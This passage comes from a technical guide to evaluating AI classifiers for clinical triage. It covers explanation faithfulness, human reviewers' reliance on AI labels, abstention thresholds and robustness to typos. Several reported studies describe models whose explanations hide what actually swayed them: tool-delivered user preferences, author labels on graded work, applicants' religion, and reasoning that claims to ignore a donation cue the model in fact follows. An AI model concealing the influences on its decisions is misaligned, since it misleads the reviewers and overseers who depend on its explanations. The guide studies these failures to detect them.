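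The stricter standard suits high-stakes settings better. If the professor's opinion changed a label, an explanation that credits independent analysis misleads the reader, even though mentioning the professor gives some warning. But a strict scorer can also be too lenient. For example, Claude counted a vague reference to the "expected format" as disclosing the answer-key tags. Young had no human labels, so it is unclear which method was most accurate.

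The choice of scorer also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the keyword-and-vote method but seventh with Claude as the scorer, while OLMo 3.1 32B rose from ninth to third.

Anthropic reported a disclosure rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young reported 74.8% and 94.8%. Young's two figures differ only in scoring method. Anthropic's study also used less explicit hints and possibly another version of the model. Figures from different papers therefore cannot show which of two models is more faithful. A fair comparison needs the same cases, hints and scorer, and Young recommends reporting results from at least two scorers.

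The measured rate also depends on which text is scored. In *Lie to Me*, keyword matching found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that the prompt required them to select exactly one answer, so many replies may have been too short to mention anything. In either case, a clinic whose nurses see only the final explanation should score that text.

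### Checking the scorer against people

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows that a scorer can be reliable on one question but not on another. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether solutions to maths problems in eleven languages had the correct answer. For each solution that didn't, it also judged whether the model that wrote it had noticed an essential part of the problem and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers who judged 179 of the same solutions agreed with Claude almost perfectly on correctness (κ = 0.932) but hardly better than chance on the reason for failure (κ = 0.093).

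A second group of native speakers judged the wrong answers and agreed fairly well with the first (κ = 0.659, on the 121 answers where both gave a definite judgement), which suggests that the reason for failure is not too subjective to score. When Beesetty then gave Claude the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on 106 answers. Most of the problem was in the original prompt, which had a broader definition and told Claude to look for evidence of every type of failure.

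An evaluator who scores explanations with an LLM should also have two people score a sample independently. If the two people agree with each other but not with the LLM, the LLM's prompt probably needs work. Disagreement between the two people probably means that the definition they are applying needs work.

### Hints that reach the model in other ways

Most planted-hint tests put the hint in the question, but a classifier may also get information from a patient's record or a database search. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions with two opposing sides, such as a county vote on resettling refugees. The prompt revealed which side the user preferred, either in the user's message or in data returned by a software tool.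 It either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails.

The researchers checked whether the models' reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models wrote such a decision less often when the user's preference came from a tool than from a user message, and also less often when they had to infer the preference. Answers that followed the preference with no such decision in the reasoning were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came from a tool.

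These figures may overstate hidden influence. Answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of cases, but because there were only two sides, some would have matched without being influenced by it. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without knowing the preference. The comparison between sources is more reliable than the absolute rates. Using GPT-5.6-Luna as a second scorer raised every model's disclosure rate but didn't change the main findings.

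Asking the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in undisclosed tailoring between tool data and user messages in seven models. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common with user messages, so a smaller gap alone does not show that a model has improved.

### Do LLM judges rationalise their verdicts?

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether LLM judges rationalise, meaning that they reach a verdict for one reason and justify it with another. The researchers had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare pairs of summaries. In most experiments, the same LLM wrote both summaries, which had the same content in different words. The researchers could then change an irrelevant cue, such as a label naming the supposed author, without changing the evidence.

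The judges worked in one of three ways. Some gave a verdict with a short explanation, and some considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict. Others wrote notes with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they could not change.

In one experiment, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The table shows how far verdicts shifted towards the padded summary, and how many explanations used language consistent with the padding, such as praise for detail.

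| | Verdicts that moved to the padded summary | Explanations that fitted the padding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict with short explanation | 4 to 11 points | 30% to 55% |
| Criteria first | 9 to 14 points | 48% to 70% |
| Evidence first | 0 to 2 points | 15% to 26% |

This is reasonable evidence of rationalisation, since the padding added nothing of value. Listing criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding, perhaps because it gave them more ways to justify preferring longer text.

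The evidence from author labels is weaker. When judges first saw swapped labels and then the correct ones, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed under the simplest method, compared with 5% to 22% under the evidence-first method. But the judges never reconsidered with the labels left uncorrected, so some verdicts may have changed only because the judges were asked again. When the verdict stayed the same, at most about 43% of explanations leaned towards the label, which is below the 50% or so expected from wording that favoured neither label.

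Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Evidence-first judges also called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, which was correct but left few verdicts for a cue to change. Triage has no tie option, so the method needs separate testing there.

Stronger models can also fail to mention what swayed them. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI graded responses labelled as the work of different LLMs, although a single LLM had written them all. The agents gave higher scores to responses attributed to more capable models, and mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced them. Telling the agents to rate fairly removed the bias from Anthropic's agent but not from OpenAI's. Evaluators who use an LLM to score explanations should therefore hide which model wrote each one.

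### Does the test lose its signal?

A planted-hint test can't show whether a model's explanations disclose what swayed it if the hints never change the label. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem and argue that it makes such tests unsuitable for frontier models, which increasingly ignore the hints. They cite the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model card, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated evaluation for faithful reasoning.

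The disclosure rate is hard to estimate when hints rarely change the decision. If a hint sways 1% of 500 cases, the evaluator has only five explanations to score. Even if all five disclose the hint, the true disclosure rate could be as low as 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95% takes 59 swayed cases with no omissions, which means planting hints in about 5,900 cases at the same 1% rate. Random label changes could easily outnumber those the hints cause.

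Mayne and colleagues prefer to measure normalized simulatability gain, which is how much explanations help an observer predict the model's other labels. This measure works even when hints don't change a model's labels, but it is an average, and they acknowledge it may not be enough for safety-critical uses.

The main reply is that a rare influence can still harm many people. One that sways 1% of decisions affects 10,000 people in every million. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for small influences on loan, hiring and university admission decisions. An LLM proposed details that might matter, then wrote two versions of each application that differed in only one such detail. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where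 the two versions received different decisions.

That percentage probably understates disclosure, because some decisions differ by chance. The study's p-value implies that about 350 decisions differed, of which roughly 220 favoured the minority-religion version and 130 went the other way. If chance explains those 130 and an equal number in the opposite direction, religion swayed about 90 decisions. If the 43 or so explanations that cited religion all belong to those 90, almost half were disclosed. Even on this generous reading, religion would have decided about 50 applications without the explanation mentioning it.

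A model that ignores one kind of hint may also respond strongly to another. Betley and colleagues asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the note, so about half of its estimates should have fallen on each side. If 90% fall on the good side, the implied share of biased responses is

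(0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 80%

The result was about 80% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 16% for GPT-5.6. Gemini's reasoning often disclosed that it was aiming for the good cause, whereas Claude's often claimed to ignore the donation. The researchers warn against using these results to rank models, partly because they developed the tasks mainly on Claude. The bet is also artificial, but it shows that evaluators whose hints have no effect should try other influences before concluding that a model has nothing to disclose.

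### What a pass proves

A model that discloses the hints planted in a test, as judged by the scorer used, may still conceal others. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest disclosure rate of the 12 models, 84.9%, but disclosed the hint about its own earlier answer only 16.7% of the time.

A model's use of a hint may be particularly easy to miss when the hint leads to the correct answer. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A triage model could appear to assess symptoms well while copying the urgency from a nurse's note, and a test that plants only wrong suggestions would not detect this.

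A model that says it followed the receptionist's suggestion passes the test even if it classes an emergency as routine, so the clinic also needs to count swayed labels as robustness failures. Decision models give no reasons, so only the first three steps of the test apply to them. For either kind of classifier, the most useful hints to plant are those found in real cases, such as a previous triage level, a relative's opinion or a note from the referring doctor.

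## How human reviewers use explanations and abstentions

Abstentions and explanations reduce harm only if they help human reviewers make better decisions, so an evaluator has to test the reviewers and the classifier together.

### What to measure

Suppose a nurse reviews 100 triage labels, 80 of them right, and can keep or change each one.

| | Nurse keeps the label | Nurse changes it to the right one | Nurse changes it to a wrong one | Total |
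| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier right | 72 | – | 8 | 80 |
| Classifier wrong | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

Four rates describe the result:

- Joint accuracy is the share of final labels that are right: (72 + 6) / 100 = 78%.
- Over-reliance is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer accepts, the definition in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022): 12 / 20 = 60%.
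- Under-reliance is the share of right labels that the reviewer rejects: 8 / 80 = 10%.
- Recovery is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer replaces with the right one: 6 / 20 = 30%.

The nurse made the results slightly worse, since the classifier alone was right 80% of the time. If a is the classifier's accuracy, u is under-reliance and r is recovery, then

joint accuracy = a × (1 − u) + (1 − a) × r

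Review therefore helps only if (1 − a) × r is greater than a × u. This condition becomes harder to meet as classifiers improve. If the classifier is right 95% of the time and the nurse corrects 30% of its errors, she must reject fewer than 1.6% of its correct labels for her review to help.

A reviewer who accepts a wrong label might have made the same mistake alone. Evaluators can check for this by recording the reviewer's answer before showing the classifier's. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) then calculates how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Evaluators should also record review time, because it limits how many cases a clinic can refer to reviewers.

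### Do explanations help people catch errors?

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved visual pattern puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing a model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

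The other two experiments compared separate groups of 20 students, and each group received a different kind of support. One experiment used harder visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers chose ten items, six of which the model answered correctly.

| | Agreed when the model was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Joint accuracy |
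| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles, LLM explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The August 2026 revision of the paper reports that recovery on the puzzles did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support (p = .055), so the gap between 16.2% with explanations and 37.5% with probabilities is not strong evidence for showing probabilities. The revision also has a new title and now concludes that no single kind of support works best for every task.

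Each group had 20 students, so a real difference could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. The comparison is also weakened by the use of two models, with explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probabilities from a specialised image network. The two models may have made different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others.

On the LSAT questions, by contrast, students with explanations written by ChatGPT-5 were significantly more accurate than every other group, and only they beat the model's own 60%. The evidence on recovery is less certain, because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a pattern of shapes. The probabilities were also less useful here, because ChatGPT-5 often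 gave its wrong answers a probability close to 1. Explanations may also help with triage messages, because these are text, but even the best group failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

Explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so accuracy did not improve. They also made decision times vary widely.

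Developers may get more helpful explanations by training models on how real people respond to them. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) did this for people judging whether a text was written by a human or an AI. Readers of the trained explanations correctly identified 60.8% of AI-written texts, over 12 percentage points more than readers of any other kind of explanation. Training on decisions simulated by an LLM worked much less well. An LLM simulating the reader reached 76.4% accuracy with the untrained explanations, far higher than people did, so evaluators should not use simulated reviewers to predict how real ones will perform.

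### Overall accuracy, confidence and similar cases

A system can also tell reviewers how far to trust each label. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of doing this with 272 people, who judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The labels came from a conventional classifier, not an LLM, and 32 of the 40 were correct.

| What participants saw | Average score |
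| --- | --- |
| No prediction | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people who saw no prediction. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can't help a reviewer decide which predictions to doubt.

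The researchers selected the model's eight errors so that the case-specific numbers were low for four and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with showing the prediction alone, low numbers reduced the odds that people followed the wrong prediction by about 40% to 45%. High numbers multiplied those odds by 2.8 when shown as a confidence score and by 1.9 when shown as accuracy on similar people. Such numbers therefore help only to the extent that they are lower for wrong predictions than for right ones.

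*Beyond Confidence Scores* (September 2026), which applies these results to physicians, describes information on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support this. When the AI was confidently wrong, people who saw its accuracy on similar cases followed its prediction more often than people who saw the prediction alone. They followed it less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not significant. The participants were also members of the public who learned after every decision whether they had been right, feedback that physicians often do not get.

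### When the adviser sometimes abstains

When an AI abstains on some cases, people may treat its advice on the others differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 455 people, who made eight personal finance decisions (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, October 2026). One group received AI advice every time. The other group knew that the AI would advise selectively, and saw only "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

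| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among everyone else was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' responses was (p = .016). People's view of their own expertise predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy on the questions did not.

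Wolczynski and colleagues argue that abstention spared the self-rated experts the effort of weighing every recommendation against their own view. These participants did report less mental effort, but the paper estimates that this accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point increase.

The advice was always correct, so the experiment cannot show whether self-rated experts would also accept more wrong advice. The abstentions were random, whereas a classifier with a threshold abstains when its confidence is low. A clinic that introduces abstention should therefore check whether its nurses start accepting more of the classifier's errors as well as more of its correct labels.

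### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Reviewers also sometimes need to abstain, for example when a patient's message leaves out a fact they need to decide. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table gives the share of questions that people declined.

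| Experiment | No AI | AI advice | No AI, money at stake | AI advice, money at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 2: the same, with prewritten answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 3: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 4: reminder of the stakes before each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 5: advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

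In the third experiment, without money at stake, access to AI advice cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Putting money at stake made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still declined to answer far fewer questions than people without AI advice.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain this, because the advice was usually wrong. But people who expected the AI to be right had a good reason to answer. The experiments show what happens when people trust an unreliable adviser, not how often current models would mislead them. Several newer models often answered the easier questions correctly.

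A classifier that shows its best guess when it refers a case could have a similar effect. If a nurse receives the message that breaks off after "I have had this for forty minutes and" and sees "routine" beside it, she might accept the label instead of phoning the patient. The experiments did not test this, but a clinic could test it by hiding the guess from half of its nurses.

### Do reviewers correct the cases they are sent?

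Hiding the model's guess from reviewers may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (August 2026) had 2,000 people judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, using web searches if they wished. GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, supplied a calibrated probability for each statement. In two of the arrangements, the program decided the cases where GPT-4o was confident and referred the rest to people. The times are averages over all statements, including those no person saw.

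| Who decided | Accuracy | Time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without GPT-4o | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who saw GPT-4o's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4o if confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| GPT-4o if confident, otherwise people who did not | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Referring only the uncertain cases to people worked better than having people decide every case, and took less than half the time. Showing people the probability on referred cases made no significant difference.

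The reviewers were still far from reliable. In an earlier stage of the experiment, where GPT-4o's probability was 50%, people were right only 62% of the time. If an error is weighted ten times as heavily as a review, Chow's rule puts the best confidence threshold for abstaining at 0.90 when reviewers make no errors, but at 0.52 when they are wrong on 38% of referred cases.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the avoidable mistakes to people's overconfidence in what they had found out for themselves. Statements that participants rated as certainly false were true 29% of the time. An earlier study of professional radiologists instead found too little trust in the AI, so results from the public may not apply to clinicians.

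Human reviewers improve accuracy less when the model is better. The researchers project that GPT-5.6 Sol with web search would be right 86.4% of the time alone and 86.7% with the best policy for referring cases to people. If people saw its probabilities and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. This assumes that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

Whether abstention is worthwhile can depend on how well reviewers correct the cases they are sent. The clinic's classifier gets 110 of 1,000 messages wrong. At its high threshold, it accepts 700 messages, 21 of them mislabeled, and refers 300, of which it would have mislabeled 89. If the nurses decide every referred message correctly, 21 errors remain. If they see the classifier's labels and do as well as Cohen and colleagues' best LSAT group, about 91 remain. If they do only as well as the students who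 saw probabilities did on the visual puzzles, about 128 remain, more than the 110 with no review.

Nurses know far more about triage than those students knew about the puzzles, so they may do much better. A clinic can test this by adding messages with known correct labels to the review queue, including some the classifier got wrong, and measuring recovery and under-reliance for these messages.

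## Combining the three criteria in one evaluation

A model can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on spreadsheets that either lacked the evidence for an answer or kept it in a different layout. GPT-5.5 was best at declining the tasks without enough evidence, though it earned only 24% of the available credit. It ranked sixth at keeping its correct answers when the layout changed, and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first. An evaluator therefore has to measure every criterion and how the criteria affect one another.

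### Using a clean-text threshold on noisy text

Misspellings can change a label, its confidence score or both. A threshold that met an error limit on tidy text may therefore accept too many wrong labels on real messages. To measure this, an evaluator fixes the threshold on clean text and calculates

threshold gap = (selective risk on noisy text) − (selective risk on clean text)

The evaluator should also report coverage for both versions, because the gap can look small when the classifier abstains on most of the noisy text.

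In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) tested classifiers on short requests to a voice assistant, each with five possible intents. They set thresholds on many samples of clean requests, aiming for at least 95% accuracy among accepted requests. They then applied these thresholds to requests with typos in 10% of the words, swapped words, and missing punctuation and accents. The table compares Jev with a version of Laya they fine-tuned for the task.

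| | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Thresholds that missed the target, clean | Thresholds that missed the target, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

Thresholds from Learn then Test also failed on noisy text, which the method's guarantee does not cover. Both models reached 95% accuracy on clean text without abstaining, so the thresholds could let them answer nearly every input, and a small loss of accuracy on noisy text was enough to miss the target.

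High confidence gave little protection against badly placed typos. When the researchers searched for the most damaging typo in each of 200 Portuguese requests, a single typo changed Laya's decision in 27.5% of them. Among all the decisions that one or more typos changed in the search, the median probability before the change was 0.9999.

If the gap is large, the evaluator can set a new threshold on noisy calibration cases. If the new threshold meets the limit at a useful coverage, the old threshold was the problem. If no threshold does, the confidence score may no longer separate right labels from wrong ones well enough. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) measured this loss of separation in a language model solving maths problems. The AUROC of the model's confidence fell from 0.666 on clean text to 0.633 with real human misspellings and 0.575 with artificially transposed letters.

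### Cases that move between the program and a nurse

A perturbation can leave a message's label unchanged but move its confidence score across the abstention threshold. This change determines whether a nurse reads the message, but the ordinary flip rate does not count it. The table shows a hypothetical example with 1,000 messages.

| | Accepted after typos | Referred after typos | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
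| Accepted on the original | 645 | 75 | 720 |
| Referred on the original | 45 | 235 | 280 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

Coverage falls only from 72% to 69%, but 120 messages move between the program and a nurse. The measure for this is

referral flip rate = [(accepted → referred) + (referred → accepted)] / (all cases)

Here it is 12%, even if all 1,000 labels stay the same. The 45 messages that the program newly accepts deserve the most attention because a nurse would have read them if the patients had typed more carefully. As with labels, the evaluator should measure how often identical reruns produce the same kind of change.

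When abstention is left to the model, the wording of the conversation can greatly change how often it abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), adding a confident earlier statement by the assistant cut Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. Adding a user who insisted on a claim raised gpt-oss's rate by 41.3 points. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, which counted "I cannot confirm this" as an abstention.

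A software update can also move cases across a threshold without changing any probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* found that an update to Ollama, a program for running open models, changed the formula for its "confidence" field. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old version returned 0.632 and the new one returned 0.844. A clinic with a threshold of 0.80 would have referred that message before the update and accepted it afterwards.

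### Explaining labels that change

Random label changes limit how well explanations can score on the prediction test. To estimate the limit, an evaluator runs each case several times, takes the share of runs that give its most common label, and averages that share over all cases. If the average is m, nobody can predict a single run correctly more than m of the time. The evaluator can then calculate

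share of possible gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (m − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, as in the earlier example, and m is 0.92, they provide 0.09 of a possible 0.22 gain, or 41%. With few runs, m is too high. If a label is a coin flip, for example, m averages 0.75 with three runs, although the true limit is 0.50.

Abstention does not filter out unfaithful explanations either. Brom and Weigang deleted words from 1,000 requests, starting with those the explanation ranked highest, and measured how fast the decision's probability fell. The correlation between this measure of faithfulness and the original probability was never stronger than 0.38, and its direction differed between versions of Laya. One request's probability of 0.997 depended almost entirely on a single word, while for another request, with a probability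 of 0.9999, no single-word deletion changed the decision. Evaluators should therefore report faithfulness separately for accepted and referred cases, because people may never check the explanations for accepted ones.

### Why a stable explanation need not be faithful

A small edit to a text can change the explanation for its label even when the label stays the same. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, compared two older encoder models, which score a text against fixed labels, with four decoder LLMs, which predict the next token. They took 200 texts from each of three datasets of film reviews and news and made 18 altered versions of each text, which gave 64,800 cases across the six models. To explain a label, they deleted one word at a time and found the word whose removal lowered the label's probability most. The explanation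 flip rate is the share of cases in which the edit changed this word.

| | Explanation flip rate | The same, label unchanged | Labels that stayed the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT (encoder) | 47.5% | 47.1% | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa (encoder) | 46.5% | 46.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7% | 12.5% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0% | 13.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9% | 10.5% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 98.5% |

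The average was 47.0% for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders, a 73% reduction. The encoders had the most stable labels but the least stable explanations. The researchers, from the software company Workday, report that auditors objected to encoder explanations in staff and compliance screening because correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

The comparison does not show that decoders are more stable because of their design. The smallest decoder has over 50 times as many parameters as either encoder, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. RoBERTa's results are also suspicious, because its label stayed the same even when the edits deleted or shuffled a fifth of the words. The paper reports neither the encoders' accuracy nor any fine-tuning on these tasks. An encoder with an untrained output layer could give nearly every text the same label, and tiny differences in probability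 would then decide the top word. If that happened here, the 73% figure is weak evidence about encoders in real use.

An explanation can also be stable without being faithful. A program that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable whatever the model relied on. The study's own method can behave this way. If a model's probability stays at 1.00 whichever word is removed, every word ties, and the method picks the leftmost one.

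Like other deletion tests, this method can give misleading results when facts overlap. In an invented stroke case from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a decision model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. The note mentioned both a drooping face and slurred speech, so deleting any one word changed the probability by less than 0.01. The five top-ranked words included "droop", but also "minutes", "glasses" and "arrived". An explanation that lists such words could mislead a nurse even if it were the same on every run.

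A faithful explanation should change if a typo makes the model rely on a different symptom, so not every change in an explanation is a fault. To tell faithful changes from faults, an evaluator can measure the explanation flip rate on cases whose label stayed the same, then test each version's explanation by changing the facts it cites.

### Weighted totals and disqualifying failures

Combining a classifier's results into one score can hide differences among those results. The table shows two hypothetical classifiers with the same average.

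| | Accuracy | Labels unchanged by typos | Faithful explanations | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier P | 96% | 97% | 50% | 81% |
| Classifier Q | 82% | 81% | 80% | 81% |

P ranks first if the weight on accuracy is doubled, but Q does if the weight on faithfulness is doubled instead. Readers also can't tell from the average that half of P's explanations are unfaithful.

The alternative is a rule under which any serious failure disqualifies a response. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, applied such a rule to questions about residential leases in New South Wales, Australia. A response counted as trustworthy only if it met every requirement that applied to it and contained no serious failure:

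trustworthy = (no serious failure) × (law correct) × (evidence sound) × (right decision whether to answer)

Each term is 1 or 0, so one zero makes the result zero. The rule drops requirements that do not apply, so a response that correctly abstains does not need to state the law. The seven kinds of serious failure include materially wrong legal information, a fabricated citation, law from the wrong jurisdiction, and answering when the system should have asked for a missing fact.

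The researchers tested five versions of a system on 300 questions, adding one safeguard at a time. Two legal experts judged the responses independently, with substantial agreement (κ = 0.78).

| Version | Accuracy | Trustworthy | Serious failure | Right type of response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 68.3% |
| + check that sources apply | 83.0% | 65.7% | 15.7% | 68.7% |
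| + select evidence before writing | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% | 69.0% |
| + check statements against sources | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 69.0% |
| + choose to answer, ask, abstain or refer | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% | 88.7% |

Between the first and last versions, accuracy rose by less than two points, which could easily be chance, while serious failures fell from 62 responses to 17. Measuring accuracy alone would have shown almost no benefit from the safeguards.

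The table's counts for the fourth version don't fit the definition of a trustworthy response. The definition requires the right decision about whether to answer, yet the table lists 234 trustworthy responses and only 207 of the right type. At least 27 responses of the wrong type were therefore counted as trustworthy, and the paper does not explain why. It also does not say whether the experts knew which version had written each response.

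The study provides stronger evidence for the scoring rule than for any classifier. It tested question answering with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and did not test whether rewording the questions changed the answers. Its evidence check assesses whether the cited law applies and supports the claim. This does not measure faithfulness, because a citation can support an answer without having influenced it.

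Disqualifying rules have weaknesses too. If each of seven checks wrongly flags 1% of flawless responses, and the mistakes are independent, about 7% of flawless responses fail. Such a rule also cannot rank two systems that both pass. Weighted totals suit harms that an organisation can weigh against each other, such as a false alarm and the use of a nurse's time, and Chow's rule for abstention depends on such weights. A clinic can therefore set firm limits on the failures it would not trade for anything else, then choose the classifier with the lowest weighted total among those that meet the limits.

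### What can be compared across tasks

A classifier with a 20% flip rate on one task may be no less robust than a classifier with a 10% flip rate on another, because the tasks may differ in how many labels they have, how long the texts are and how severe the edits were. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, BERT's explanation flip rate was 41% on short film-review snippets and 59% on full reviews. Disclosure rates for planted hints are also hard to compare across evaluations, since they depend on the hint and the scorer.

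The choice of denominator also matters. On one of the two datasets in *TrustDABench*, layout changes made 35% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's initially correct answers wrong, compared with 17% of GPT-5.5's. But Qwen's average loss across all questions was smaller (8.1 points against 9.2) because it had fewer correct answers to lose.

Comparing paired differences is safer. The evaluator runs both classifiers on the same cases with the same edits, calculates the difference between their results on each task, and compares those differences across tasks. This shows whether one classifier's advantage is consistent, though the size of the advantage still depends on the task.

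The evaluator should keep the results for each task separate, because opposite changes can cancel out in the total. *SecJev* (2026) describes a decision model for security work and tests it with reworded questions. For the 9-billion-parameter version, rewording lowered accuracy from 95% to 89% on one task and raised it from 88% to 95% on another, and the net loss across all tasks was one correct answer. On a third task, accuracy changed by one percentage point, although only 77% of the answers stayed the same.

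Two classifiers' abstention can be compared fairly by their selective risks at equal coverage on the same task, even if their confidence scores use different scales. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separately squared its confidence scores and took their square roots. Accuracy at each abstention rate did not change, because neither operation changes the order of the cases. Selective risk also depends on how hard the task is, so 3% at 80% coverage may be excellent on one task and poor on another.

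Staying within an error limit can be meaningless if coverage, the share of cases a classifier answers, is close to zero. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a method for limiting errors when the type of case changes. The method never exceeded a 5% error limit in 54 tests on two models, but it answered none of the altered cases with one model and 1.4% with the other. The researchers call the result vacuous.

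Evaluators also need to keep the prompt and generation settings fixed when comparing abstention methods. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that, in language models, small changes to the worked examples in the prompt or to the generation settings can outweigh the effect being studied.

### Confidence intervals and McNemar's test

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with a measured one. For x failures in n independent cases, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

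[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

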